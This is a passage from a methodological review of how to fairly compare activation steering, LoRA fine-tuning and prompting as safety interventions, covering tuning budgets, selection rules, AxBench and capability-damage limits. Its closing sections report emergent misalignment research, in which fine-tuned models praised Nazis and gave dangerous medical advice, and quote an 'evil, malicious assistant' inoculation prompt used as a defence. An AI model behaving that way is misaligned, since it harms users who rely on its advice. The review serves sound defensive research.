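| Configurations tried | Layers, strengths, learning rates, seeds, prompt drafts | A new strength needs no retraining, but a new learning rate does |
| Human effort | Hours spent on prompts, contrast pairs and search ranges | Much of it happens before anyone keeps records |
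| Run-time cost | Extra processing for each request | A long safety prompt adds some every time, and LoRA merged into the weights adds none |

Suppose an experimenter has 200 labelled prompts and a model whose residual stream has 4,096 entries. Difference of means runs the model once on each prompt to compute a steering vector. A LoRA run might go through the data ten times, and each training pass takes roughly three times as much compute as running the model, so LoRA uses about 30 times the compute. The experimenter could equalise compute by giving difference of means 6,000 prompts, but then it would have more examples than LoRA. Stopping LoRA a third of the way through its first pass would also equalise compute, and both methods would be given the same 200 prompts, but LoRA would never see most of them. The parameter counts also differ, since the steering vector has 4,096 numbers and even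 a rank-1 LoRA addition to one 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 8,192.

The experimenter has to decide which budgets matter for the question being tested. To test whether an activation-level *signal* generalises further, the two methods need the same examples, label information, gradient steps, trainable parameters and number of configurations. The easiest way to match these is to train the same LoRA adapter with two different losses. Irpan and colleagues came fairly close with ACT and BCT, which shared prompt pairs and trainable weights and each had a learning-rate sweep. Compute can differ a little, as long as the experimenter reports it.

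A developer who wants to know which method to *use* should instead fix total compute and staff time, and let each method spend them in its own way. If steering is cheap to tune, the extra trials are a real advantage of steering. For a model that serves millions of requests, run-time cost may matter more than either. And anyone who wants to know the best that each method can do should keep searching with both until further trials stop helping. These comparisons could have different winners, so a paper needs to state which one it makes. (Off-target KL, which measures how far a method shifts the model on unrelated prompts, is a property of the finished model and needs a separate control.)

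### What extra trials are worth

Suppose two methods are equally good. Across reasonable settings, each method's validation scores average 70 and follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 4 points. A team tries $n$ settings at random and keeps the best. Its expected score is

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(X_1, \dots, X_n)] = \mu + c_n\,\sigma$$

where $\mu$ is the mean, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation and $c_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution.

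| Settings tried | $c_n$ | Expected best score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 70.0 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 74.7 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 77.5 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 80.0 |

A team that tries 5 settings of one method and 20 of the other will find a gap of 2.8 points on average, even when neither method is better. This gap is about seven times the average difference between ACT and BCT on sycophancy.

A sealed test set doesn't necessarily remove this gap. If the settings differ in quality, the longer search has found a better one, and the full 2.8 points will reappear on new questions. If the settings are equally good and their scores differ only by sampling luck, the gap will disappear. If luck accounts for half the variance, 1.4 points will remain. A fair comparison therefore needs a more equal search as well as fresh test questions, which only correct inflated scores.

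Even when methods get equal numbers of trials, which one looks better can depend on that number, because some methods are more sensitive to their settings than others. If one method's scores across settings have a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 2, and another's have a mean of 66 and a standard deviation of 6, the first leads by 4 points on average with one trial each. When each method's best score is kept, the second is slightly ahead on average after five trials and leads by 77.2 to 73.7 after 20. Steering may well resemble the second method, since weak steering does nothing and strong steering garbles the text.

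Matching compute can make the number of settings tried for each method unequal again. If one LoRA run uses as much compute as testing 20 steering strengths, five runs use as much as testing 100. With the numbers in the table, steering would gain 5.4 points from the longer search. A developer with a fixed budget should count that gain, but a researcher testing whether activation-level signals generalise further should exclude it.

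Tuning has changed rankings in practice. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) compared their own tuned versions of methods that learn how to act from recorded behaviour with the original code, run at its creators' recommended settings or the closest ones available. Across 49 shared datasets, the method BCQ beat IQL before tuning and lost to it afterwards. The tuned versions also used different code, so tuning may not explain the whole reversal.

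A search can also be too narrow. Omi and colleagues checked whether their best runs had settings unusually close to the edge of the search range, which would have suggested that better settings lay outside it. The best tenth of runs were hardly more likely to be near an edge than the rest. The same check takes little extra work for steering strengths and learning rates, and it gives some protection against a carelessly chosen range for the baseline.

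### Plotting score against effort

A single best score doesn't show how many trials produced it. *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (2021) gives the example of RoBERTa, a language model that outperformed its predecessor BERT partly because its developers had a larger tuning budget. *Show Your Work* (2019) proposed plotting the expected best validation score against the number of trials. A team can draw the whole curve from one random search of $B$ trials by estimating the average best score it would have obtained with only $n$ of them.

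With the scores in ascending order, $v_{(1)}$ to $v_{(B)}$, the average over every possible group of $n$ trials is

$$\hat V_n = \frac{1}{\binom{B}{n}} \sum_{i=n}^{B} \binom{i-1}{n-1}\, v_{(i)}$$

The term $\binom{i-1}{n-1}$ counts the groups in which $v_{(i)}$ is the best score. Suppose five trials score 60, 62, 63, 65 and 70 on in-distribution validation data. Of the ten possible pairs, 70 is the best score in four, 65 in three, 63 in two and 62 in one, so the expected best of two is 66.3.

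A study of generalisation benefits from a second curve plotted beside this one. The experimenter still picks the trial with the best validation score in each group, but records that trial's score under the held-out shift. Suppose the five trials, in the same order, score 50, 55, 52, 54 and 51 under the shift.

| Trials | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected validation score | 64.0 | 66.3 | 67.8 | 69.0 | 70.0 |
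| Expected score of the same choice under the shift | 52.4 | 52.5 | 52.0 | 51.6 | 51.0 |

Here, more tuning raises the in-distribution score by six points but slightly lowers the score under the shift. If one method had five trials and its rival had one, the method with five would appear to generalise worse because of its extra tuning. To draw the second curve, the custodian of the sealed tests has to run every frozen configuration once and withhold the results until nobody can change the methods.

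Such curves also let researchers with different budgets compare results. *Random Search Hyper-Parameter Tuning* (2022) explains how to estimate what the team with the larger budget would have achieved with the smaller one. The right-hand end of a curve is the least reliable because it depends on a few top scores. *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* compared three ways of estimating the curve and found that the unbiased one varied most from one search to the next.

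The calculation assumes that every trial is an independent random draw. It doesn't work for a safety prompt that someone rewrites after reading each round of failures, because each draft depends on the earlier ones. One would have to repeat the whole process with several people, each allowed the same number of drafts.

*Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) sets out a rule of this kind for a competition between training algorithms. Each entry gets 20 trials on each task, with settings drawn from a range that its designers submit and that must be the same for all tasks. The organisers choose the best trial on validation data and score it on test data. They repeat the search five times from scratch and score the median, as if five separate practitioners had tuned the algorithm. Entries that tune themselves compete under separate rules.

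That rule covers the search but not the work that went into choosing the submitted range. A designer could spend months finding good settings and then submit a narrow range around them, but they gain less from this because the range must suit every task. A comparison of safety methods could likewise require one range of layers and strengths for honesty, refusal and sycophancy.

### Choosing settings without seeing the test

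Researchers have to decide which data to use for choosing the best settings, however many trials they run. For example, a team that builds two methods from English requests and wants to test them in Korean could choose the settings on new English requests, on Spanish requests, or on Korean ones.

Choosing settings on English (in-distribution validation) uses only data the team would have in practice, and it works to the extent that good settings for English are also good for Korean. Choosing them on Spanish uses a *validation shift*, a change of the same general kind as the test shift but not the same one. This can be sensible for a team that expects to use its model on new languages. However, the Spanish data are additional information, so both methods must have them, and the result then concerns transfer to a new language after settings were chosen on another.

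Choosing settings by their results on the Korean requests would exaggerate generalisation, because those requests stand in for situations that the developers did not foresee and couldn't have tuned for. Tuning on half of the Korean requests and scoring on the other half would remove the inflation from luck, but it wouldn't fix this problem, because the settings would still reflect knowledge of Korean.

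### The precedent from image classification

Researchers in *domain generalisation* have already faced this problem. They train an image classifier on several kinds of picture, such as photographs and cartoons, and test it on a kind it has not seen, such as sketches. By 2020 they had published dozens of special methods for the task. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a test suite, and used it to compare eight of these methods with plain training on seven datasets.

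Several of the eight methods resemble internal-state interventions. CORAL and MMD, for example, add a loss that makes a network's internal features similar across the training domains, whereas plain training only penalises wrong predictions. The researchers tried 20 random settings for each method and test domain, and repeated the entire study three times with new settings, seeds and data splits. They applied three selection rules to the same sets of 20 runs. The table shows percentage accuracy averaged over the seven datasets.

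| Method | Chosen on the training domains | Chosen by leaving out one training domain at a time | Chosen on the test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 |
| CORAL | 67.2 | 63.9 | 69.1 |
| MMD | 66.8 | 64.7 | 69.4 |
| IRM | 66.0 | 62.9 | 69.2 |

Under each rule, no method beat plain training by more than one point on average. Before DomainBed, papers had reported clear improvements over plain training. In DomainBed, plain training beat the best earlier result on all four datasets where the researchers made that comparison, by 0.8 to 2 points. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute this partly to tuning, but also to a larger network, stronger data augmentation (such as random crops and colour changes) and, on one dataset, more training images. The special methods lost their lead when plain training had all of these advantages too.

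The selection rule mattered most on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which colour predicts the label, but the strength or direction of that relationship varies by domain. IRM is designed to learn features for which one classifier is best in every training domain. When the researchers chose settings by validating on the training domains, plain training scored 52.0% and IRM 51.8%. When they validated on the test domain, plain training rose to 58.5% and IRM to 70.2%. Some IRM settings evidently came closer to ignoring colour, but they probably scored worse in training-domain validation because colour was useful there. Across the other six datasets, IRM trailed plain training by almost two points even with test-domain selection.

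The same thing could happen with a safety method. A steering strength that captures harmful intent might do slightly worse in-distribution than one that captures alarming words, and the usual search would then discard it. The method would then fail in a developer's hands, even if a good setting exists. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore treat a method without a selection rule as incomplete. They allow selection on the test domain only if the result is labelled exploratory, the number of looks at the test domain is limited, and the result is never compared with baselines tuned without such selection.

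Validating on shifted data does not always help. Holding out one training domain at a time for validation lowered the average score of plain training by 3.2 points, 2.5 of which came from Colored MNIST. The held-out domain has to differ from the training data in much the same way as the test data does.

Some recent papers still use the test domain to select models. *Preserving Silent Features for Domain Generalization* (2024) dropped DomainBed's random search because it took too much compute, and chose settings by accuracy on the test domain. It took its baselines from the results DomainBed reported under test-domain selection, so at least the method and its baselines followed the same rule. *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) chose the model that did best on validation data from the test domain.

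Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) argue in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* that applying the same tuning rule to every model is often enough for a fair comparison. They trained 36,000 models on two image tasks and three language tasks, and compared choosing among 30 settings on a validation set with choosing among the same 30 on the test set. Choosing on the test set inflated scores, but for 20 of 24 combinations of model and task the inflation was smaller than the ordinary variation between repeated runs. Rankings barely changed as long as every model was tuned on the test set. However, comparing a model tuned on the test set with one tuned on the validation set favoured the test-tuned model.

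Their validation and test sets came from the same distribution, so the two searches had the same winner in over 40% of runs on each image task. That agreement disappears when the test set comes from a held-out, shifted distribution. On Colored MNIST, IRM went from level with plain training to almost 12 points ahead when both were selected using the test domain. Applying the same selection rule to both methods therefore doesn't keep a comparison of generalisation fair in the way it seems to for an ordinary benchmark.

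### AxBench

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), the best-known comparison of steering with output-level methods, shows how many budgets can differ at once. It tested how well each method could make Gemma 2 bring a given concept into its answers. It used 500 concepts at each of two layers in the 2B and 9B models, with 144 examples per concept, half of which contained the concept. The final score, from 0 to 2, was the harmonic mean of concept, relevance and fluency that Yang and colleagues later used.

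The benchmark includes *sparse autoencoders*, which are networks trained without labels to rebuild a model's activations from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. A language model then describes each direction, or *feature*, and adding the feature to the activations should make the described concept appear in the model's text.

| Method | Source of the training signal | Strength tuned per concept? | Score, 2B | Score, 9B |
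|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by another model | None | No | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT (learned activation edit) | Text | No | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Full fine-tuning (20 concepts only) | Text | No | 0.68 | not tested |
| LoRA | Text | No | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 (learned steering direction) | Text, with a penalty on activations | Yes | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference of means | Activations | Yes | 0.24 | 0.24 |
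| Sparse autoencoder | Activations, unlabelled | Yes | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Steering vector trained on text | Text | Yes | 0.04 | 0.02 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that prompting performs best, followed by fine-tuning, and that sparse autoencoders are not competitive. On the 2B model, though, prompting and LoReFT performed equally well. Wu and colleagues count LoReFT as fine-tuning, although it edits activations at run time, so the results don't divide neatly by where a method acts. The methods that learned from text mostly did better, but the steering vector trained on text was a striking exception.

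Steering got more tuning than prompting. For each concept, the researchers tried 14 steering strengths on five instructions and scored the best one on five others, but they drafted only one prompt. A lack of trials therefore can't explain why difference of means scored so far below prompting. Differences in information might explain some of the gap, because the prompt-writer received the same description that the judge later used for scoring, whereas difference of means had to recover the concept from examples.

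Other budgets worked against steering. Every steering vector acted at one layer, while the settings for LoRA and LoReFT list four. To save compute, the researchers also chose the training settings of the learned steering methods by how well they *detected* a concept, not by how well they steered. The published grid for ReFT-r1 on the 2B model has 192 combinations and the one for the text-trained vector has 48, but a long search on the wrong score may be of little use. This could be part of the reason why the text-trained vector did so badly. In Yang and colleagues' tests on the same 2B model, such a vector added more than twice as much of the concept as difference of means did. (The ten concepts used for tuning were also among the test concepts, but ten out of 500 can't have moved the averages much.)

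AxBench shows that the methods differ greatly in how strongly they work on ordinary, in-distribution requests, and that part of the difference may come from how people tuned them. It does not directly test whether those effects generalise under a shift.

### The case for autoencoders, reopened

Jørgensen and Hansen argued in *Steering LLMs?* (May 2026) that AxBench had underrated sparse autoencoders. Their procedure differed from AxBench's in at least seven ways. With it, autoencoder features steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as AxBench's LoRA models on several sets of topics, though prompting still worked best.

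| Choice | AxBench | Jørgensen and Hansen | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts | Descriptions written by a language model | Tags that people gave to Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball" | Probably easier for every method |
| Features tested | A random sample | The 50 feature–tag pairs that matched best | Favours autoencoders |
| Strength | Best of 14, chosen on 5 instructions | Best of 20, chosen on 15 | Favours autoencoders |
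| Edit | Add the feature's direction | Fix the feature at a chosen value | Unclear; it lowered scores in AxBench |
| Autoencoder | Versions that already had descriptions | Sparser versions | Small, by their own test |
| Layers of the 9B model | 20 and 31 | 17 and 32 | Unclear |
| LoRA baseline | Trained on each concept | Score copied from AxBench | Not a matched comparison |

Their procedure treats each feature as a small classifier. It measures how often the feature is active in a post, predicts a tag if that frequency passes a threshold, and compares the predictions with the tags that users chose. It then drops rare tags and features with little estimated effect on the output, and keeps the 50 best feature-tag pairs.

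Most of the improvement seems to come from this selection. As a control, Jørgensen and Hansen tested 100 random features with their original descriptions, and these scored about as badly as in AxBench. If the random features had the same search over strengths, the longer search can't have helped much. In another test, they used the original descriptions for both groups, and the selected features still steered better.

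Selecting features is legitimate, since any user would want one that works. Selecting feature-concept pairs biases the comparison, because it drops every concept for which the autoencoder has no good feature, while LoRA's score includes all the concepts in its test. A developer who needs a model to be honest can't switch to another concept, such as baseball, just because the autoencoder represents it better. The curated GENIES shifts have the same bias, since researchers kept the cases on which LoRA did badly.

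Wu and colleagues describe choosing a separate strength for each concept in AxBench, so autoencoders already had that advantage. Jørgensen and Hansen say AxBench used one strength for all features, and present their separate strength for each feature as a correction. Their method changed the number of strengths and the number of instructions used to choose between them.

The copied LoRA score is a larger problem. They reran prompting but not LoRA, and prompting scored higher on the new tags than on the old descriptions. The tags are therefore probably easier, and LoRA might have improved on them as well. They reply that simpler tags can't fully explain the result, because steering almost caught up with prompting on the concept score alone. But keeping only the best-matched pairs would close that gap too.

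They were careful in some ways. They tuned the procedure on layer 32 and seven forums, then also reported results for layer 17 and four other forums that they had not used for tuning. They also report that they could not steer Llama 3.1 8B well with the autoencoders available for it. The results show that some autoencoder features steer far better than AxBench's average suggested, but not that autoencoders match LoRA given equal effort.

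For a matched comparison, researchers would have to fix the list of concepts before looking at any features, and count a concept with no usable feature as a failure. LoRA and difference of means would need training data for the same concepts, including the tagged posts that the autoencoder's procedure used. Every method with an adjustable strength would get the same 20 strength values and the same 15 instructions, and prompting could have 20 drafts.

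## How can capability damage be controlled for?

Even with equal tuning budgets, one method may reach a given in-distribution effect by breaking the model while another leaves it intact. The broken model can look just as safe, because a model can't fulfil a harmful request without understanding it and writing a usable answer. Suppose two interventions give these results on 100 prompts.

| | Misbehaves | Garbles the answer or refuses needlessly | Behaves well |
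|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| Method A | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| Method B | 20 | 50 | 30 |

A and B each produce 20 bad answers, so measuring misbehaviour alone misses that B leaves fewer good answers than no intervention. Bad answers make up 20 of B's 50 usable answers, compared with 20 of 100 for A. Counting only usable answers only partly fixes this, because the model may break down mainly on the prompts where it would otherwise have misbehaved. Reporting the shares of good, bad and unusable answers is safer.

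Damage can also look like generalisation. Suppose that under a held-out shift B still misbehaves on 20 of 100 prompts but now spoils its answers to 70. Its misbehaviour rate hasn't changed, so the effect seems to transfer perfectly, yet only ten good answers remain. Damage often grows under a shift. Of 13 methods for which Yang and colleagues report results in new languages, 11 lost more relevance there than in English and nine lost more fluency. Experimenters therefore need to measure damage under the shift as well as in-distribution.

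A model that refuses everything is harder to spot, because its refusals are fluent. The problem shows up only when the model is tested on harmless requests, and the results can reverse the ranking of two methods, as they did for ACT and BCT.

### Trade-off curves and damage limits

Most methods have a setting, such as steering strength or number of training steps, that increases both the effect and the damage. Comparing methods at one setting each is often inconclusive, because one has the larger effect and the other does less damage. Running each method at many settings and plotting effect against damage gives a better comparison. If one method has a larger effect at every level of damage that both curves cover, it has the better trade-off.

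The curves may also cross. Suppose that at losses of 1, 3 and 10 points of general accuracy, steering reduces misbehaviour by 20, 30 and 50 points, while fine-tuning reduces it by 10, 35 and 40. Steering is better if the largest loss a developer can accept is 1 point or 10, and fine-tuning is better if it is 3. Someone who wants a single answer has to fix this limit in advance.

A test of generalisation must also compare the methods at equal in-distribution effect, but settings with equal effects may cause different amounts of capability damage. One solution is to discard every setting that exceeds the damage limit, then match the remaining settings on effect.

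Yang and colleagues drew trade-off curves for 23 methods on Gemma 2 2B and 9B, including prompting, LoRA and full fine-tuning. They measured damage with eleven metrics, which cover relevance, fluency, knowledge, language understanding, maths, instruction following, truthfulness, two kinds of social bias, jailbreak success and needless refusals. For each metric $j$, they divided the loss by the metric's range to get $d_j$, then averaged:

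$$D = \frac{1}{11}\sum_{j=1}^{11} d_j$$

A-PSR, the learned steering method whose strength varies by token, raised the concept score, which runs from 0 to 2, by 1.20 points on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger. Its damage, measured by $D$, was 0.11 and 0.12 respectively. It beat the written prompt on AxBench's score, but no steering method had a larger effect than the prompt on either model without also doing more damage.

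The average $D$ also has weaknesses. A value of 0.09 could mean that every metric fell by nine points, or that one fell from perfect to zero while the rest held steady. Gains also cancel losses, and three of the metrics can improve when a model breaks. For example, a garbled reply to a harmful request doesn't count as a successful jailbreak, and random answers show no consistent social bias. In Yang and colleagues' plots of individual capabilities, some steering methods do less damage than the prompt.

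AxBench's harmonic mean also hides trade-offs between its concept, relevance and fluency scores. If a method raises an answer's concept score from 1 to 2 but lowers its relevance score from 2 to 1, and fluency stays at 2, the overall score stays at 1.5.

### Choosing a strength under a damage limit

*How Far Can You Steer?* sets a limit that each capability test must meet separately. It applies this to difference-of-means steering on four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and hallucination. The protocol has five steps:

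1. *Build the direction.* Compute a vector at every layer from a construction set, which for sycophancy has 900 questions with two opposed answers each. Rescale the vectors so that those for different behaviours have the same length within a layer.
2. *Choose the layer.* On separate validation questions, add and subtract the vector at every layer and find where this changes the behaviour most. Try nine strengths, from −2 to 2, at the nine layers around that point. Keep the layer with the largest combined effect in the two directions. Capability scores play no part yet.
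3. *Choose the strength.* At that layer, measure each strength's effect on three capability tests. Keep the strength that changes the behaviour most without breaking the damage limit.
4. *Freeze everything.*
5. *Confirm on fresh data.* Run new behaviour questions and new capability questions. A failure here never leads to a new choice.

The capability tests are MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a text), with 1,418 to 1,500 questions each for selection. Let $L_k(\alpha)$ be the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy on test $k$ at strength $\alpha$. A strength is allowed under a limit $\varepsilon$ if

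$$\min_k L_k(\alpha) \ge -\varepsilon$$

Taking the minimum across tests keeps a gain on one test from offsetting a loss on another. Using the lower end of the interval means that a strength passes only if the data make a loss larger than the permitted one unlikely. A strength of zero is always allowed, so the procedure can result in no steering.

Four models, seven behaviours and two directions (increasing or decreasing the behaviour) give 56 cases for each limit. A non-zero setting survives if its effect on fresh questions is reliably above zero and the results of all three capability tests are again within the limit.

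| Damage limit | Non-zero settings chosen | Survived | Share of non-zero settings | Share of all 56 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 37.5% | 16% |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 72.7% | 71% |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 76.8% | 77% |

Across all the non-zero settings, the probability of the intended answer rose by an average of 0.125 on validation questions and 0.124 on fresh ones. At the 1-point limit, 23 of the 24 settings kept their behavioural effect, but only nine passed the capability tests again.

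Noise probably accounts for some of those failures, as the paper acknowledges. Suppose steering changes whether the model is right on 4% of 1,500 questions, with as many improvements as losses. The confidence interval reaches about one point below the observed change. A setting that does no net harm would therefore pass a 1-point limit on one test only about half the time, and one that passed by luck could easily fail on new questions. With a 3-point limit it would almost always pass. A strict limit requires more questions, and halving the margin of error takes four times as many.

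### Damage that the chosen tests missed

The settings chosen under the 3-point limit did more harm on two tests that were not used to choose them. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell by 10.24 points on average. Perplexity on ordinary text, a measure of prediction error, rose by 6.63%. The maths test had only 64 questions, so the loss was statistically clear in just 14 of the 56 cases. The size of the average loss is also uncertain, because every case used the same questions.

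The format of the tests may explain the difference. In the three protected tests, the model chooses between given answers, whereas a maths solution is many tokens long. The steering vector acts on every token, and an early mistake can make the rest of the solution wrong.

Steering also left some written answers unfinished. The researcher asked each model 24 open-ended questions per behaviour and collected three answers to each question, one steered towards the behaviour, one steered away from it and one unsteered. In 12 of the 288 sets of three answers, at least one answer was still running after 4,096 tokens. All 12 sets came from Llama 3.1. Seven of its 24 answers did not end when the vector weakened refusal, and five of 24 did not end when the vector strengthened hallucination. The researcher removed these sets before judging the rest. Removing them simplifies a study of one method's behaviour,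 but a comparison with fine-tuning should count unfinished answers as failures, because removing them would delete steering's worst results.

Among the answers that remained, only sycophancy changed as intended in both directions. On a scale from 0 to 4, it averaged 1.35 when steered down, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 when steered up. Hallucination rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 whether it was steered up or down.

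Limiting capability damage doesn't ensure that an intervention generalises either. The researcher rebuilt the sycophancy vectors from questions about language-technology research and tested them on political questions, then did the reverse. In the nine cases where the vectors had a clear effect on the subject they were built from, the median share of that effect retained on the other subject was 46.5%. The researcher didn't run the same tests on prompts or fine-tuned models, so there is no comparable figure for either.

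### Fine-tuning under the same limit

Fine-tuning fits the protocol once it has an adjustable strength. LoRA supplies one after training, because an experimenter can multiply the learned addition by a number $\lambda$ before adding it to the weights:

$$W' = W + \lambda BA$$

Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives the original model, and $\lambda = 1$ gives the fully trained one. As with a steering vector, testing nine values takes no more training than testing one. Saved checkpoints offer a second scale, from lightly to heavily trained. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) uses earlier checkpoints, a form of early stopping, to limit a harmful side effect of fine-tuning, and tests this on models with 4 to 671 billion parameters.

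| Step | Steering | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Build | Compute vectors from the construction set | Train on the same set |
| Choose where and how to act | Layer | Layers to train, learning rate |
| Choose the strength | Multiplier on the vector | Multiplier on the LoRA addition, or a checkpoint |
| Freeze and confirm | Fresh behaviour and capability questions | The same questions |

The two methods need the same limits and the same number of strengths. The protected tests should also cover the damage typical of each method. Strong steering tends to garble long answers, and safety fine-tuning tends to make models refuse harmless requests, so a set of only multiple-choice questions would miss both. A safety prompt has no numerical strength, but an experimenter can write versions ranging from mild to strict and put them through the same steps.

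### Defences against emergent misalignment

Sometimes fine-tuning damages a model by making it misbehave. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code without mentioning the flaws, and the models then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*, where training on a narrow kind of bad answer makes a model misbehave on unrelated questions.

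Companies that let customers fine-tune their models have reason to prevent emergent misalignment, but a defence that did so by stopping the model from learning would be useless to those customers. In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026) therefore measured each defence's side effects as well as how much misalignment it prevented. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B with LoRA on 5,400 subtly harmful answers about code, law, medicine or security, one subject at a time.

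Two of their defences penalise the model for drifting away from its original self, and differ in where they measure the drift. The first is the KL penalty, which compares token probabilities on the training data. The other compares residual streams at every fifth layer and is called LDIFS. With $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ for the usual fine-tuning loss, $\theta_0$ for the original weights and $x$ for the collected activations, the losses are

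$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}(\theta, \theta_0) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \lambda\, \lVert x_\theta - x_{\theta_0} \rVert^2$$

Two other defences push the model towards bad behaviour during training and stop afterwards. The idea is that the weights need not change to produce the bad trait if something else already supplies it. *Preventive steering* adds an "evil" vector to the activations, while *inoculation prompting* puts "You are an evil, malicious assistant" in the system prompt. The vector is the difference between the model's activations under an evil system prompt and a helpful one, so the two defences carry similar information.

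The last defence mixes 5% ordinary examples into the training data. The researchers chose examples to which deliberately misaligned models assign much lower probability than the aligned model does, and left out refusals.

They tested *broad misalignment* with 24 open-ended prompts and *narrow misalignment* with 30 held-out questions from the training subject. A language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, and as incoherent if it scored below 50 for coherence. Narrow misalignment shows how much of the training task the model learned, so a high figure is good for a defence. The table averages the results for the four subjects and adds two harmless tasks: arithmetic in which symbols such as + and × swap meanings, and reading questions in Faroese. All figures are percentages.

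| Defence | Broad: misaligned | Broad: incoherent | Narrow: misaligned | Swapped arithmetic correct | Faroese correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 18.1 | 35.7 | 34 | 42 |
| KL penalty | 1.6 | 1.3 | 19.2 | 0.3 | 45 |
| Feature-distance penalty | 18.8 | 17.8 | 36.0 | 34 | 39 |
| Preventive steering | 0.8 | 4.1 | 22.8 | 35 | 49 |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5 | 14.0 | 34.6 | 36 | 43 |
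| Selected ordinary data | 1.0 | 13.4 | 36.3 | 36 | 40 |

Selected data gave the best overall trade-off because it nearly eliminated broad misalignment without impairing learning. It produced more incoherent answers than preventive steering or the KL penalty, but fewer than training with no defence.

### Probability penalty against feature penalty

The two penalties use the same data and change the same model weights, but comparing them isn't a clean test of whether a signal works better on outputs or on activations, because the feature-distance penalty had little effect. The researchers tried both penalties at five strengths from 0.01 to 1, and the feature-distance penalty gave much the same result as no defence at every strength. Broad misalignment was 18.8% with that penalty and 1.6% with the output-level one.

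Giving the penalties equal weights doesn't make them equally strong, because the penalties measure drift in different units. As written, the feature-distance penalty sums squared differences over every token and thousands of coordinates, so a weight of 1 should have a large effect. Perhaps the code scales the distance down, or the penalty has some other fault. A fair search would have raised the weight until the model learned less of its training task. No tested setting worked, so the result can't show how well a feature penalty generalises.

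The researchers chose a weight of 0.1 for the KL penalty because it cut broad misalignment by more than 90% and left some narrow learning. For the feature-distance penalty they reported the largest weight, since the choice made no difference. They chose a strength of 5 for preventive steering because it reduced broad misalignment most. These are different rules, and a KL weight of 0.3 would have reduced broad misalignment further than preventive steering did. The whole sweep gives a fairer picture:

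| Setting | Broad: misaligned | Broad: incoherent | Narrow: misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, 0.03 | 10.7% | 3.7% | 34.4% |
| KL penalty, 0.1 | 1.7% | 1.2% | 19.3% |
| KL penalty, 0.3 | 0.04% | 0.5% | 4.5% |
| Preventive steering, 1 | 5.3% | 20.0% | 32.4% |
| Preventive steering, 3 | 1.2% | 10.2% | 26.4% |
| Preventive steering, 5 | 0.8% | 4.1% | 22.8% |

For a similar amount of broad misalignment, preventive steering let the model learn more of the narrow task than the KL penalty did, but more of its answers were incoherent. (The figures for a KL weight of 0.1 differ slightly from those in the previous table because the paper gives two results for that setting on law, 2.2% and 3.0%. Single runs evidently vary by that much.)

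The KL penalty failed on swapped arithmetic because it discourages any change in probabilities on the training examples themselves, and the original model assigns very low probability to the right answers there. The penalty didn't harm performance on the Faroese task, so the problem may be confined to tasks that contradict what the model has already learned.

### Preventive steering against inoculation prompting

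Both defences in this pair train the weights on token probabilities. They differ in whether the temporary push is applied through the activations or the prompt, so an advantage for preventive steering would not show that activation-level training signals are better.

At the published settings, preventive steering prevented far more broad misalignment than the inoculation prompt did, but it also blocked more narrow learning. Qwen2.5-32B showed the same pattern. With no defence, broad misalignment was 30.3% and narrow misalignment was 44.4%. Preventive steering reduced these to 0.6% and 13.1%, and the inoculation prompt reduced them to 4.5% and 31.7%. The vector at strength 5 may simply have been a stronger intervention than a one-sentence prompt.

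The sweep on the 7B model contains one comparison in which both methods learned the narrow behaviour almost equally. On medical data, narrow misalignment was 52.6% with preventive steering at strength 1 and 52.5% with the inoculation prompt. Broad misalignment was 2.5% with steering and 9.8% with the prompt, and steering also gave fewer incoherent answers (2.8% against 4.8%). This favours the internal method, but the comparison uses only one run of each method and one prompt wording.

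On code, the same steering strength cut broad misalignment from 4.0% to 0.7%, but the share of broad answers that were incoherent rose from 19% to 55%. An incoherent answer can't count as misaligned, so capability damage could account for the entire drop.

The coherence score is doubtful. The judge marked 44% of the model's security answers as incoherent after training on harmful security advice, compared with 0.2% after training on good security advice. Both training sets consist of fluent text written by Claude, so the judge probably mistook some bad advice for incoherent text. If so, some of the apparent damage is misbehaviour. Scoring fluency and content separately would help distinguish the two.

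Reinforcement learning reversed the ranking. Qwen2.5-3B improved from 66% to 91% on school maths with no defence, did equally well with the inoculation prompt, and reached 88% with the KL penalty at 0.1. With preventive steering, it stayed at 66% at strength 1 and fell to 38% at strength 5. A model in reinforcement learning learns from its own attempts, and the evil vector probably made those attempts worse.

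Kaczér and colleagues did not check any of these settings on a held-out test. They chose most of the strengths using the same runs, datasets and questions behind the published results, so a defence tried at five strengths had an advantage over the single inoculation prompt.

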